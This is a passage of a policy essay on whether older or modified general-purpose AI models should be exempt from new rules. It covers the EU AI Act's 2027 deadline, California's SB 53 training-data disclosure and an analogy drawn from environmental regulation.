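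*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, concerns companies that adapt an old general-purpose model, such as a retailer that fine-tunes GPT-3.5 to answer customers' questions. If the original model came out before August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to comply with the Act. But the Act left it unclear whether a version that the retailer released after August 2025 would get the same extra time. The firm argued that every such version should get it, shortly before EU guidelines on the subject were due.

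One reason Simmons & Simmons gives is that a retailer can't properly explain how it changed a model's architecture if the original developer never had to document it. Another is legal uncertainty, since any line between minor and major changes may be arbitrary and hard for a small company to apply. The firm also warns that customers could sue the retailer over its small modification while the developer of the original model remained protected.

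These are good reasons to exempt a small company that makes a minor change. They are weaker when someone retrains an old model extensively, perhaps giving it new abilities or removing its safeguards. Exempting every modification would treat both cases alike, although only the second is likely to make the model much more dangerous. For general-purpose models, the damage would be limited because the extra time ends in August 2027.

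Regulators can also impose some requirements on old systems with missing records. A separate California law, summarised in SB 53, required developers to publish documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, so some developers had to document data they had chosen years earlier. Regulators could also ask for new tests of an old model, since these tests need access to the model but not its training records.

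Exemptions are also politically convenient. Stavins recalls that car owners in California defeated a proposal in the 1960s to make them retrofit their cars. Existing owners know what such a rule would cost them and can organise against it, which future buyers rarely do. Similarly, protests by GPT-4o's users persuaded OpenAI to bring the model back in August 2025, but nobody could organise the people whom a safer replacement would have protected.

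Stavins favours abolishing age-based environmental rules, and argues in The Environmental Forum (2005) that this view is compatible with strong support for environmental protection. For AI, lawmakers could take the smaller step of giving every exemption an end date, as the EU has done for public authorities, and letting providers make safety improvements in the meantime without losing it. Regulators would then have to distinguish safety improvements from ordinary upgrades, which is difficult when a provider replaces an old model with one that is both safer and more capable.
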